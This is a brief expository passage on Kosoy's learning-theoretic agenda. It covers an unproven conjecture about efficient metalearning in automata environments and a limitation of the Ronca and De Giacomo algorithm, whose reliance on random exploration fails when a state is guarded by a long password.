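Kosoy expects efficient metalearning algorithms to exist when small automata with some Knightian uncertainty can describe the simplified environment, but she hasn't proved it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* discusses an algorithm by Alessandro Ronca and Giuseppe De Giacomo for environments based on automata. The algorithm assumes that random actions are likely to reach every state, which is false if the agent must enter a long password to reach some state. Simulations don't remove this difficulty, because random actions in a simulation are also unlikely to enter the password.
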